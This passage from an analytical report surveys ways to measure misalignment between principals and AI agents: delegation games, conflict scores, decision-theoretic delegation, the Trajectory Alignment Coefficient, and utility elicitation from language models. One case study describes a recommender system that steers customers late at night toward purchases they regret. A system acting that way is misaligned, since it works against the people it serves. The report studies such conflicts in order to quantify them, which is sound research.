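For the cars, w₀ is 3 and w* is 4. Competent cars with a collective capability of 0.5 therefore average at least 3.5, whether through communication, promises, traffic rules or anything else. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because agents with identical goals can still fail to coordinate on the best one.

Measuring individual and collective capability from the same behaviour would give contradictory results. When the cars split up, the one on the beachfront gets 2 but could have got 3 on the autobahn, so its individual capability would be 0 even though the two cars cooperate perfectly. Individual capability must therefore describe how well an agent does when it plays for itself, and collective capability how well the agents do together (author's own inference). A principal who sees only one of these kinds of behaviour can't tell the two capabilities apart.

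### The five desiderata

Sourbut and colleagues want their measures to satisfy five conditions:

1. Alignment and capability, individual and collective, can occur in any combination.
2. Individual alignment is perfect exactly when two preferences are identical, and at its minimum exactly when they are opposite. Collective alignment is perfect exactly when all preferences are identical.
3. Agents with maximal capabilities achieve the highest possible welfare for themselves. If each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, they achieve it for the principals too.
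4. If a group is perfectly aligned collectively, everyone can get their best outcome at once.
5. Individual measures don't change if everyone's preferences stay the same, and collective measures don't change if the group's ranking by total welfare also stays the same.

They prove that when any three of the measures are held fixed, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. Capabilities describe how agents play, so they can vary while the payoffs stay the same. To change individual alignment, one changes the principals' utilities and keeps the agents' fixed. To change collective alignment, one changes the agents' utilities and adjusts the principals' accordingly.

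The second and fourth conditions hold as stated, but the converse of the fourth does not. The passengers' collective alignment is only 0.63, yet both get their best outcome when the first car takes the beachfront and the second the autobahn (author's own arithmetic). Low collective alignment means that the agents' preferences differ over some outcomes, but not necessarily over which one is best. The collective half of the fifth condition requires the agents' utilities to be affinely independent.

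The third condition needs an extra assumption, which Sourbut and colleagues describe as calibration between principals and agents. Suppose two principals value one outcome at (10, 0) and another at (0, 5). Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences, but the first agent's utilities are a tenth the size of its principal's, so the agents value the outcomes at (1, 0) and (0, 5). The agents maximise their own total by choosing the second outcome, which gives the principals a total of 5 instead of 10 (author's own example). Without calibration, perfect agents guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result, one that nobody can improve for one principal without making another worse off.

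Sourbut and colleagues argue that it makes sense to add up the utilities of machines even if machines have no wellbeing. They say cooperation only requires improvements for all sides, and the weights on the utilities describe which available compromise the agents choose. A principal can then ask whether its agents choose the compromises that would best serve the principals' own welfare.

### A bound on the principals' loss

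The main theorem puts these pieces together. For n principals, the shortfall between their highest possible average utility and what they actually get is at most

(4K/n) × Σ Pᵢ(1 − individual alignmentᵢ)
+ r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − collective capability) × (w* − w₀)]
+ R

The first line is the loss from misaligned agents. Pᵢ is the size of principal i's utility, so misalignment causes a larger loss for a principal with more at stake. K converts the norm into a maximum difference at any single outcome, and K is 1 for the ordinary L2 norm. The proof uses the 2e argument again.

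The second line is the cost of individual incompetence, followed by the cost of collective incompetence. The factor r converts the agents' utilities to the principals' scale. The remainder R comes from poor calibration. It can be made zero if the ratio of the size of a principal's utility to the size of its agent's is the same for every pair, or if the agents are perfectly aligned collectively.

Slight incompetence in each agent can cause a large joint loss. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose the first of three options. If one chooses the second option, the other can get at most 0.01, and gets 0.0099 by choosing the second option too. The third option always gives 0 to whoever picks it. When both choose the second option, each gets 99% of what it could get given the other's choice, but less than 1% of what it would get if both chose the first (author's own example). Sourbut and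 colleagues prove that such games exist for any level of incompetence above zero, though small mistakes do much less harm in many games.

For the cars, the theorem limits the passengers' loss to 4.3. Misalignment contributes 3.0, including 2.2 from the first car, and poor cooperation and poor calibration contribute about 0.65 each. The actual loss is 2.5, and the worst outcome in the table would give a loss of only 3.5 (author's own arithmetic). The bound therefore rules out no outcomes, even in a game with only four. Its breakdown is more useful because it points to the first car, which we also identified by changing one thing at a time.

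A separate result concerns the gap between the highest welfare a group can reach and its ideal welfare, where everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. This gap is at most

(K/n) × Σ sᵢ × (1 − collective alignment)

The cars' ideal average is 6, since each would do best with the autobahn to itself, but they can reach only 4. The gap is therefore 2, and the formula's upper limit for it is 2.8 (author's own arithmetic). More skill can't close the gap, because it comes entirely from the cars' objectives.

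### Simulations

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure from 0 to 1, held the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. For each game, they found the outcomes that agents with the given capabilities could produce and averaged the principals' welfare over them.

The principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games because, according to the paper, it is easy to coordinate when there are few outcomes. Collective alignment, measured here between the principals, limited how high their welfare could go even when everything else was ideal.

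These results test the mathematics more than they show how real agents behave. The simulation selected outcomes using the definition of collective capability, so raising that measure removed the outcomes that were worst for the agents (author's own observation). It also considered only non-randomised strategies, because no practical method finds all the randomised near-equilibria of large games.

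Further runs used games with up to 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern persisted, but Sourbut and colleagues report that the bounds became looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. They don't put a number on this, but the way they generate utilities allows an estimate. The table shows the misalignment term alone when every agent has an individual alignment of 0.9, as a share of the gap between the principals' ideal welfare and the welfare they would have if everyone got their worst outcome (author's own estimate):

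| Outcomes in the game | Misalignment term as a share of the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 40% |
| 100 | about 80% |
| 1,000 | nearly 200% |

With 1,000 outcomes, the theorem can't rule out a total loss even if the agents are 90% aligned and perfectly capable. As with correlation, agents can score high over many outcomes and still disagree severely about one of them.

Sourbut and colleagues examined calibration separately in another set of 100,000 simulated games. When the ratios between principals' and agents' utilities were unequal, the principals lost some welfare even if the agents were perfectly aligned and achieved their own highest welfare.

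### What the model leaves out

Each principal in a delegation game has exactly one agent, who acts for no other principal. This excludes a firm that hires two buying agents, or a broker who serves several clients with different interests. The model also assumes full delegation, which excludes a passenger who takes the wheel on seeing traffic ahead. Sourbut and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions and extending the model to tasks with many steps. The definitions also assume that payoffs are known, and capabilities are much harder to estimate from observations than alignment is.

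The most important restriction for the supplier chain is that a delegation game has only one layer. It can represent the firm and B, or B and C, but B can't be both an agent and a principal in the same game. One could skip B and compare A directly with C, but only if the firm knows C's utilities. The theorem doesn't address whether individual alignment at each hop limits the misalignment between A and C.

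## How does the degree of misalignment depend on the task?

Two agents can want the same thing in one task and opposite things in another, so a single measure of their overall alignment may not describe either task. For example, the objectives of the firm A and its buying agent B have a correlation of 0.04, but both want supplier x whenever it is on offer, and they want different suppliers if only y and z are left.

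In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues more broadly that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. In his account, misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from information that the principal lacks, or from differences among the people the system affects. Reducing one of these causes doesn't guarantee reducing the others. For example, a system can pursue one group's goals accurately and openly and still work against another group.

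### Contention

Contention, a measure of public controversy, depends on both the topic and the population. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) defines it as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population hold conflicting views on a topic, divided by the highest possible value of that probability so that contention runs from 0 to 1. In an informal online poll of Americans, contention was 0.26 on whether the government should keep protecting national parks and over 0.99 on whether the country should declare war on ISIS. Contention over evolution was higher among American adults, 31% of whom said that living things had always existed in their present form, than among the scientists surveyed, 98% of whom accepted evolution.

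Contention doesn't reflect how much a disagreement matters. Among people who took a side, it was 1.00 for the Brexit referendum and 0.88 for "The Dress", a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues therefore suggest treating importance as a separate dimension of controversy.

### The conflict score

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, adapt contention to groups of people and AI systems, and build importance into the score. The calculation has five steps:

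1. List the agents and the *problem areas*, which are the matters on which their goals may conflict.
2. In each area, give each agent at most one goal and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about the area.
3. Give each pair of goals a conflict value c, the probability that they are incompatible. It is 0 for fully compatible goals and 1 for mutually exclusive ones. An agent without a goal conflicts with nobody.
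4. For each pair of agents, multiply c by the geometric mean of their weights, √(w₁ × w₂). The average over all pairs is the score for the area.
5. Average the scores of all the areas.

If every weight is 1, the score for an area is the probability that two randomly drawn agents have incompatible goals.

The supplier chain gives a small case. Treat each choice between two suppliers as a problem area. An agent's goal is to get the supplier it prefers, its weight is the difference between its two utilities, and different goals have a conflict value of 1 (author's own application):

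| | x or y | x or z | y or z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the firm | x, weight 1 | x, weight 0.5 | z, weight 0.5 |
| B, the buying agent | x, weight 0.05 | x, weight 1 | y, weight 0.95 |
| C, the sub-agent | y, weight 0.1 | x, weight 0.9 | y, weight 1 |
| Conflict score | 0.13 | 0 | 0.47 |

In the choice between x and y, A and B agree and contribute 0. A and C contribute √(1 × 0.1) = 0.32, and B and C contribute √(0.05 × 0.1) = 0.07. The average over the three pairs is 0.13. The overall score is 0.20, the average of 0.13, 0 and 0.47.

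Over all three areas, the same method gives a misalignment score of 0.23 for A and B, 0.02 for B and C, and 0.34 for A and C. The last score is larger than the other two combined, so low scores at each step of the chain don't guarantee a low score between the first and last agents (author's own arithmetic).

### What the range means

A score of 0 means that no two agents who care about the same area have conflicting goals in it. The maximum score depends on the number of goals and agents. If a large population splits evenly among k mutually exclusive goals, two randomly chosen agents disagree with a probability of about (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. Small groups can exceed this figure, although Kierans and colleagues describe it as an upper bound that scores never reach. By their own formula, two agents with opposite goals and full weights score 1 (author's own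 arithmetic). A score of 0.5 could therefore describe a large population as divided as two goals allow, or two agents whose goals are only half in conflict. Unlike contention, the conflict score has no correction for this.

Kierans and colleagues ran five sets of simulations to see how the score behaves:

- With three goals assigned at random, the score varied widely in small groups and settled down as the group grew. The number of problem areas didn't affect where it settled.
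- With more mutually exclusive goals per area, the score rose towards (k − 1)/k.
- Reducing the weight of everyone who held one particular goal reduced the score. In an area with only two goals, a weight of 0 removes the conflict entirely. With four equally common goals, the other three still conflict, and the score for that area only falls from 0.75 to about 0.38 (author's own arithmetic).
- Among 1,000 agents, the score peaked when all goals were equally common. For two goals, a 90–10 split gives 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an even split (author's own arithmetic).
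- With 120 agents and random weights, the overall score depended on the average level of conflict across areas, however that average came about.

These results follow from the formula, so they show how it behaves but are not evidence about real agents. The last result shows why the overall score can mislead. Two agents who agree completely in one area and clash completely in another get the same overall score as two who are half in conflict in both areas.

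### A recommender system and a self-driving car

The first case study involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, the system suggests familiar items and saves time. Late at night, it steers the customer towards clearance holiday goods that the customer later regrets buying and returns. Kierans and colleagues assigned a conflict value of 0.1 to every pair of goals for food. For household goods, they chose 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. With weights between 0.6 and 1, the misalignment scores are 0.09 for food, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall.

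Unlike the overall score, the area scores show the difference between the two kinds of shopping. Even 0.42 understates the worst conflict, because the customer and the recommender alone score 0.70 for household goods (author's own arithmetic).

In the second case study, a self-driving car has to make an emergency manoeuvre because a pedestrian appears unexpectedly. The scenario comes from CARLA, a driving simulator whose challenge penalises eight kinds of event, and each kind is a problem area. Both car and pedestrian want to avoid all eight, but they may disagree about how. Kierans and colleagues based the car's weights on CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. The last column assumes complete conflict (author's own arithmetic):

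| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
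| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The pair's overall score is 0.21. Kierans and colleagues then simulated 1,000 cars and pedestrians in varying proportions and found low misalignment almost throughout, even with complete conflict, because most areas had low weights. An evenly split population scores about 0.11, compared with 0.50 if every weight is 1 (author's own arithmetic).

I find these low figures more worrying than reassuring. The pedestrian's life depends on the first row, but seven less important rows dilute its effect on the score. By my arithmetic, adding eight more traffic rules that neither party cares about would halve the score again without making anybody safer. Kierans and colleagues considered making each agent's weights add up to a fixed total, but found that the number of areas then influenced the score more than the agents' priorities did.

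### What the score leaves out

The weights measure how much agents care about an area, not how much they stand to lose. If the car stopped caring about pedestrians altogether, its weight in the first row would be 0, and so would the score for that row. The measure would then show no conflict, even though the car would be at its most dangerous (author's own observation). The same happens with the suppliers if the problem area is the quality of the parts. B and C never see the parts and have no goal concerning them, so the score would be 0 even though their indifference hurts the firm.

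The measure also doesn't account for power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, because every agent is equally likely to be in the randomly drawn pair. If the shopping example had 1,000 identical customers instead of one, nearly all pairs would consist of two customers who agree. The score for household goods would fall from 0.42 to 0.002 (this report's arithmetic), even though the recommender would treat each customer as before. Drawing powerful agents more often could account for power, but Kierans and colleagues advise against it because they want the measure to help align AI more fairly.

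The model also describes only a single moment, and it assigns two agents who help each other a score of 0, the same as two who have nothing to do with each other.

### When should a principal let an agent decide?

A firm considering a buying agent already knows that the agent's goals differ somewhat from its own, and wants to know whether it would still do better by delegating. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises Dessein's 2002 result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's for the principal to rely safely on the agent's information.

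Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias. In their account, the principal is uncertain about the agent's beliefs and values, and the agent's options may differ from the principal's. They assume that both parties are rational, meaning that each assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them on evidence, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, but argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify with rational agents, it will be harder with opaque ones.

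Suppose first that the principal and the agent have the same utilities and differ only in their beliefs. The principal *values* the agent if, in every possible decision problem, she expects delegation to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. She *totally trusts* the agent if, for every quantity and every number t, she expects the quantity to be at least t on learning that the agent does. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proves that these conditions are equivalent.

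You can trust an agent in this way without adopting its opinions. In an example from the LessWrong post *local trust*, if you learned that a forecaster put the chance of rain at 75%, you would put it at 70%. You think she is slightly overconfident, but you would still let her decide any bet on rain for you, whatever the stakes, because you expect her to do better than you would without her forecast. You can trust her about rain without trusting her about share prices.

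### Why delegating every decision demands near-perfect alignment

When utilities can differ too, Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem says what it takes to value an agent. Call the agent's combination of beliefs and utilities its profile. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent is certain of its own profile;
- an agent that is indifferent between two options might choose either;
- any two acts can be combined into a third, which leads to one if a given event happens and to the other if it doesn't;
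- there are two outcomes, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and acts that lead to each of them for certain.

Under these conditions, the principal values the agent if and only if, for every profile the agent might have and every two acts a and b, the agent strictly prefers a to b whenever the principal would after learning the profile.

The proof shows that a single disagreement violates the condition. Suppose that, for one profile, the principal would prefer a and the agent would choose b. We can then construct two options that are identical unless the agent has this profile, in which case one leads to a and the other to b. The agent is certain of its profile, so it chooses the option that leads to b. The principal expects the other option to be better, so she should not have delegated this decision.

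The theorem also constrains beliefs. If the agent considers one event more likely than another, the principal must consider the first at least as likely as the second once she knows the agent's profile. An agent therefore can't make up for odd values with odd beliefs, at least not in every decision.

B would pick the firm's favourite from the full list, but it fails this test because it would choose y over z if x were unavailable, and the firm would lose 0.5. If B shares the firm's probabilities and could face any choice between gambles over the suppliers, it passes only if its utility function is a positive rescaling of the firm's. For B to pass, the firm's worst-case regret, as defined earlier, would have to be 0 (author's own derivation).

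### When delegation pays despite misalignment

Most principals delegate only some kinds of decision, which is much easier to justify than delegating all of them. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain, which the principal thinks is 50% likely. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, and the principal regards it as badly underconfident. If the estimate is 60%, she is sure it will rain, and if it is 40%, she is sure it won't. The bet costs x if it stays dry and pays 1 − x if it rains. When x is 0.5, the principal expects to gain 0 by deciding herself and 0.25 by delegating, because the agent will accept exactly when it is going to rain. When x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, delegating makes no difference. She should therefore delegate this bet at any price, although she would often disagree with the agent if she knew its estimate. At x = 0.9, for instance, an agent with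 an estimate of 60% turns down the bet, but if she knew that estimate, she would be certain of winning (author's own arithmetic).

That disagreement is only about beliefs. In another example, the agent has better information than the principal but different values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it for a payoff of 0. She would open it, for an average payoff of 2.00. Before choosing, the agent learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. An agent with her values would use this information to raise her average payoff to 2.33. But this agent values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so her average payoff is only 1.92. The information raises her payoff by 0.33 and the misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If the agent's valuation differed from hers by only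 half a unit in either direction, it would make the same decisions as an aligned agent, and the misalignment would not lower her payoff (author's own arithmetic).

Changing the values in the box to −400, 25, 100 and 225 makes the information worth much more. On her own, the principal would now leave the box closed and get 0. The agent can again rule out one value, but it cares about the square root of each gain or loss, so a loss of 400 counts four times as much as a gain of 25 instead of sixteen times. As a result, it sometimes opens the box when the principal, with the same information, would not. An aligned agent would earn her 29 dollars on average and this one earns her 23, so she should still delegate if the agent works for free (author's own arithmetic).

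Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the principal should delegate even if the agent charges 50 dollars. That is wrong in expected money, because she would lose 27 dollars on average, or 2 dollars if she pays only when the agent opens the box, as their table assumes (author's own arithmetic). The error comes from their score. When principal and agent face the same decisions, the paper compares expected losses, counting both bad gambles accepted and good gambles refused, which ranks the two exactly as expected utility does. When the decisions may differ, the paper subtracts gains from losses. This counts missed gains twice and makes caution look worse than it is (author's own derivation). I would compare expected utilities instead.

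An agent with greater *reach* has access to options that the principal lacks, so it can face different decisions. Suppose a principal gets one of three boxes at random and can open it or leave it, which earns her 0.67 on average. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also get two better boxes, and averages 1.90. She gains by delegating if she pays the agent less than 1.23 per box (author's own arithmetic). Herrmann and colleagues note that even an agent that tries to harm its principal can be worth using if its worst option is better than her best. Greater reach can also include much worse options, so it isn't always a reason to delegate.

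### Misjudging the agent

These calculations use the principal's beliefs about the agent, which may be mistaken. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make choices involving risk, delay, fairness and strategy, and then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the model's. People also expected the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. He, Shorrer and Xia accept that newer models may come closer to people's expectations, but they think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto AI.

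In their model of delegation, a user can decide using general knowledge, pay to investigate, or let an AI decide. Her loss is the squared distance between the action taken and her ideal one. Suppose investigating is too expensive, deciding on general knowledge has an expected loss of 1, and she expects the AI's bias to be half its true size. If the bias is 2.5, she expects a loss of 1.56 from delegating and decides for herself. If developers reduce the bias to 1.5, she expects a loss of 0.56 and delegates, but her actual loss is 2.25 (author's own arithmetic). Better alignment has made her worse off because she now delegates to an AI that is still worse than her own judgement.

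### Disagreement in a population or gain from delegation?

The conflict score and the decision-theoretic account can give very different impressions of the same pair of agents. Suppose the firm can't tell the suppliers apart and would pick one at random without B. If all three are available, B's choice of x raises the firm's expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If only y and z are available, B's choice of y lowers it from 0.25 to 0. Delegating to B therefore raises the firm's expected utility overall if x is available more than a third of the time. The conflict score for A and B in the choice between y and z is 0.69, and it doesn't depend on how often that choice comes up or how well the firm would do without B (author's own arithmetic).

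The expected gain is the right measure for one principal with one decision to delegate. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to know which groups a recommender system works against, since a gain for the retailer may be a loss for its customers. Conflict scores are helpful to the regulator if he or she reads them separately for each area and each pair, and ignores the overall average.

The decision-theoretic account also requires more information: the agent's likely beliefs and utilities, the decisions that will come up, and how often. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether delegating is worthwhile by trial and error, sometimes deciding herself and sometimes letting the agent decide. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm found the better policy when payoffs didn't vary much. But small differences take a long time to detect. In the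 example with −5, 3 and 8, the principal would need to see about 27,000 boxes opened or left under each policy before the difference of 0.08 exceeded two standard errors (author's own arithmetic). Herrmann and colleagues recognise that this way of learning is least suitable when the stakes are high.

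## Can alignment be measured when an agent's objective is not written down?

Every measure discussed so far requires both objectives to be known, but a firm can't look up its buying agent's utilities and may struggle to write down its own. It has to estimate both sets of utilities from choices, comparisons or behaviour. Many objectives usually fit the same evidence, and estimation errors can make two agents look more or less aligned than they are.

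### What choices reveal

Choices between gambles reveal the most, because enough of them determine B's utilities up to a positive rescaling. Choices between options with guaranteed outcomes reveal only how B ranks them, and a single choice from the full list reveals only B's favourite.

Suppose the firm sees B order x when all three suppliers are available, and assumes that B is competent. Any utility function that ranks x first fits this observation, so the correlation between A and B could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the firm's worst-case regret under B's objective. If the firm also sees B choose y over z, the correlation can be at most 0.87 and the worst-case regret must be at least 0.5 (author's own arithmetic). The firm therefore learns more from asking B to choose once between the two suppliers the firm would rather not use than from watching B order x repeatedly.

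### When competence is unknown

Even a complete record of B's choices reveals very little about its alignment unless we assume that B is competent. Suppose an agent always orders from y, the firm's least favourite supplier. It may be perfectly competent and want the opposite of what the firm wants, which in the terms of delegation games is an alignment of 0 and a capability of 1. It may also have exactly the firm's preferences and always do as badly as possible by them, which is an alignment of 1 and a capability of 0. Whatever an agent does, one can explain it in both of these ways (author's own derivation). The second explanation is implausible here, but it is much harder to distinguish slight misalignment from occasional carelessness.

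Separating the two requires a model of how agents make mistakes. A common choice is the Boltzmann rule, under which an agent chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility and β measures the agent's competence. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always chooses the best option. Mistakes are informative under this rule because an agent mostly confuses options that it values almost equally. With β = 4, B would choose x over y 55% of the time and x over z 98% of the time. The logarithms of these odds are 0.2 and 4, so the utility gap between x and y must be a twentieth of the gap between x and z, which gives B's utility of 0.95 for y (author's arithmetic).

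A wrong model of B's mistakes gives a wrong estimate of its objective. Suppose B always knows which option it prefers, but 10% of the time it pays no attention and picks at random. It will choose its preferred option 95% of the time from every pair, however close the two options are. The best-fitting Boltzmann model then puts y halfway between x and z, at 0.5, and B's estimated correlation with the firm is 0.5 instead of 0.04 (author's own arithmetic). *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Boltzmann rule with random lapses like these. It gives language models fifteen choice tasks, most of them standard in economics, and examines whether the preferences inferred from the tasks agree with those inferred from strategic interactions.

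Sourbut and colleagues explored how to infer their measures for delegation games from limited observations. They drew on earlier work that infers preferences from choices, and on work that judges an agent's capability by how well it does in new environments or with new partners. If one can observe payoffs, alignment is easier to estimate than capability, because it requires only the principal's and agent's payoffs for a random sample of outcomes. If the true correlation between their payoffs is 0.5, a sample of 100 outcomes will usually give an estimate within about 0.15 of it (this report's calculation).

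Estimating capability requires knowing the best and worst results the agent could have achieved, and the agent may never have come near either. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible responses, ranging in worth from 0 to 1, and picks one worth 0.6. An observer who has seen the payoffs of 50 random responses has a 95% chance of having missed the best one. If the best response seen is worth 0.7 and the worst is worth 0, the agent's capability will look like 0.86 instead of 0.6 (author's own arithmetic). Alignment is easier to estimate than capability when the observer sees payoffs, but not when the observer sees only behaviour, because any estimate of the agent's utility then depends on a guess about its competence.

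### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

People who can't write down a reward function can often still say which of two runs of an agent they prefer. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses such comparisons to score a candidate reward function. A person ranks a set of trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions, or ranks gambles over trajectories. The reward function ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

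(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀) × (P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

In the paper's example, a reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% risk of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The function and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A different function that ranked staying parked above a safe drive, and otherwise agreed with the person, would also score 0.67, although a car trained on it would never drive (author's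 own arithmetic). Like tau, the coefficient counts disagreements but doesn't measure how serious they are.

The score also depends on which trajectories the person sees. The paper recommends a varied set, and its experiments use trajectories from agents at different stages of training. To find out how many are needed, the researchers scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. Twelve trajectories require at most 66 comparisons (author's own arithmetic), which one person can manage. But these figures come from a grid world with 16 cells, and in a larger task such a small sample could miss disagreements.

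### Does the coefficient help people choose reward functions?

The first user study used the same grid world, where an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners each saw pairs of reward functions and tried to pick the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. In these three conditions, they picked the function that trained better agents 65%, 93% and 95% of the time, and their average workload on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83.

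However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own performance measure, not from a person's judgment, and used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The study is good evidence that the coefficient helps people match an existing standard, but it doesn't test whether human rankings are accurate enough to provide that standard.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted the weights of eight features in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw the return that their current weights gave to each clip, and the other six also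 saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the first group's final reward functions landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the second group (p = 0.042).

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The control group had five participants and a standard error that was also 0.20, which is possible only if one participant designed a function that almost always worked and the other four designed functions that almost never did (author's own arithmetic). The control group could also have calculated the coefficient from the returns and the expert's choices, so the coefficient helped by putting information they already had into a single number. Designing a reward function still took many adjustments, an average of 44 in the group that saw the coefficient and 50 in the other.

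Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward functions directly on people's comparisons. The coefficient changes in jumps, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC, which training can maximise. If the comparisons contain no errors and the approximation is made exact, every reward function that ranks all the compared pairs correctly scores equally well, so the comparisons are not enough to choose between them.

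In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on these reward functions reached an average return of 1,011, compared with 991 for the usual training method and 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. They therefore fell about 60% short of the return reached with the true reward, even with an average of 5,700 comparisons per person (author's own arithmetic). Soft-TAC did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where it cut the average lap time from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. The usual method reacts strongly to comparisons that the reward function gets badly wrong, while Soft-TAC largely ignores them. Ignoring them helps if they are human errors, but it could also hide a rare case in which the reward function is badly wrong (author's own inference).

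### Eliciting utilities from language models

Researchers can ask a language model about its preferences thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

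They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with the Boltzmann rule, the distances between utilities come from how consistently the model chooses, so they depend on the assumed form of the noise. Gambles provide a separate check, because a gamble's utility should equal the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to this. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, with cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest, compared with the 25% one would expect from random answers (author's own arithmetic for the 25%).

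Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity between their lists of utilities, which is the Pearson correlation if each list averages zero. More capable models had more similar utilities. They call this convergence and suggest that overlapping training data may be the cause. But part of the increase could come from less noise. If two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9 and half the variance in each model's fitted utilities is noise, their measured correlation will be only 0.45 (this report's calculation). More consistent answers would raise that figure without changing what the models prefer.

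The comparisons with people are more indirect. Mazeika and colleagues placed the models on a political map alongside US politicians, but they got the politicians' preferences by having a language model simulate the politicians. The distances on that map therefore show how close the models are to another model's simulation of the politicians.

### How stable are these utilities?

Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders removes some bias but can also hide it. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, as an indifferent model would (author's own derivation). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of one), its choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form by construction. One can therefore read utilities from the scores the model gives each answer. The models in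 that study rarely had circular preferences, but this coherence was separate from whether they ignored economically irrelevant features of a question.

A related problem arises when a model stands in for the principal by turning a person's description of what they want into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses offers that pair an item with a price. The compensation a model gives for accepting one offer instead of another should match the difference between its answers about each offer separately. The paper concludes that such judgments are not self-consistent.

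Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the basic result with seven newer models and outcomes in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. They then asked whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Three language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced which:

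| First prompt compared with second prompt | Share of decided pairs won by the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, compared with one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

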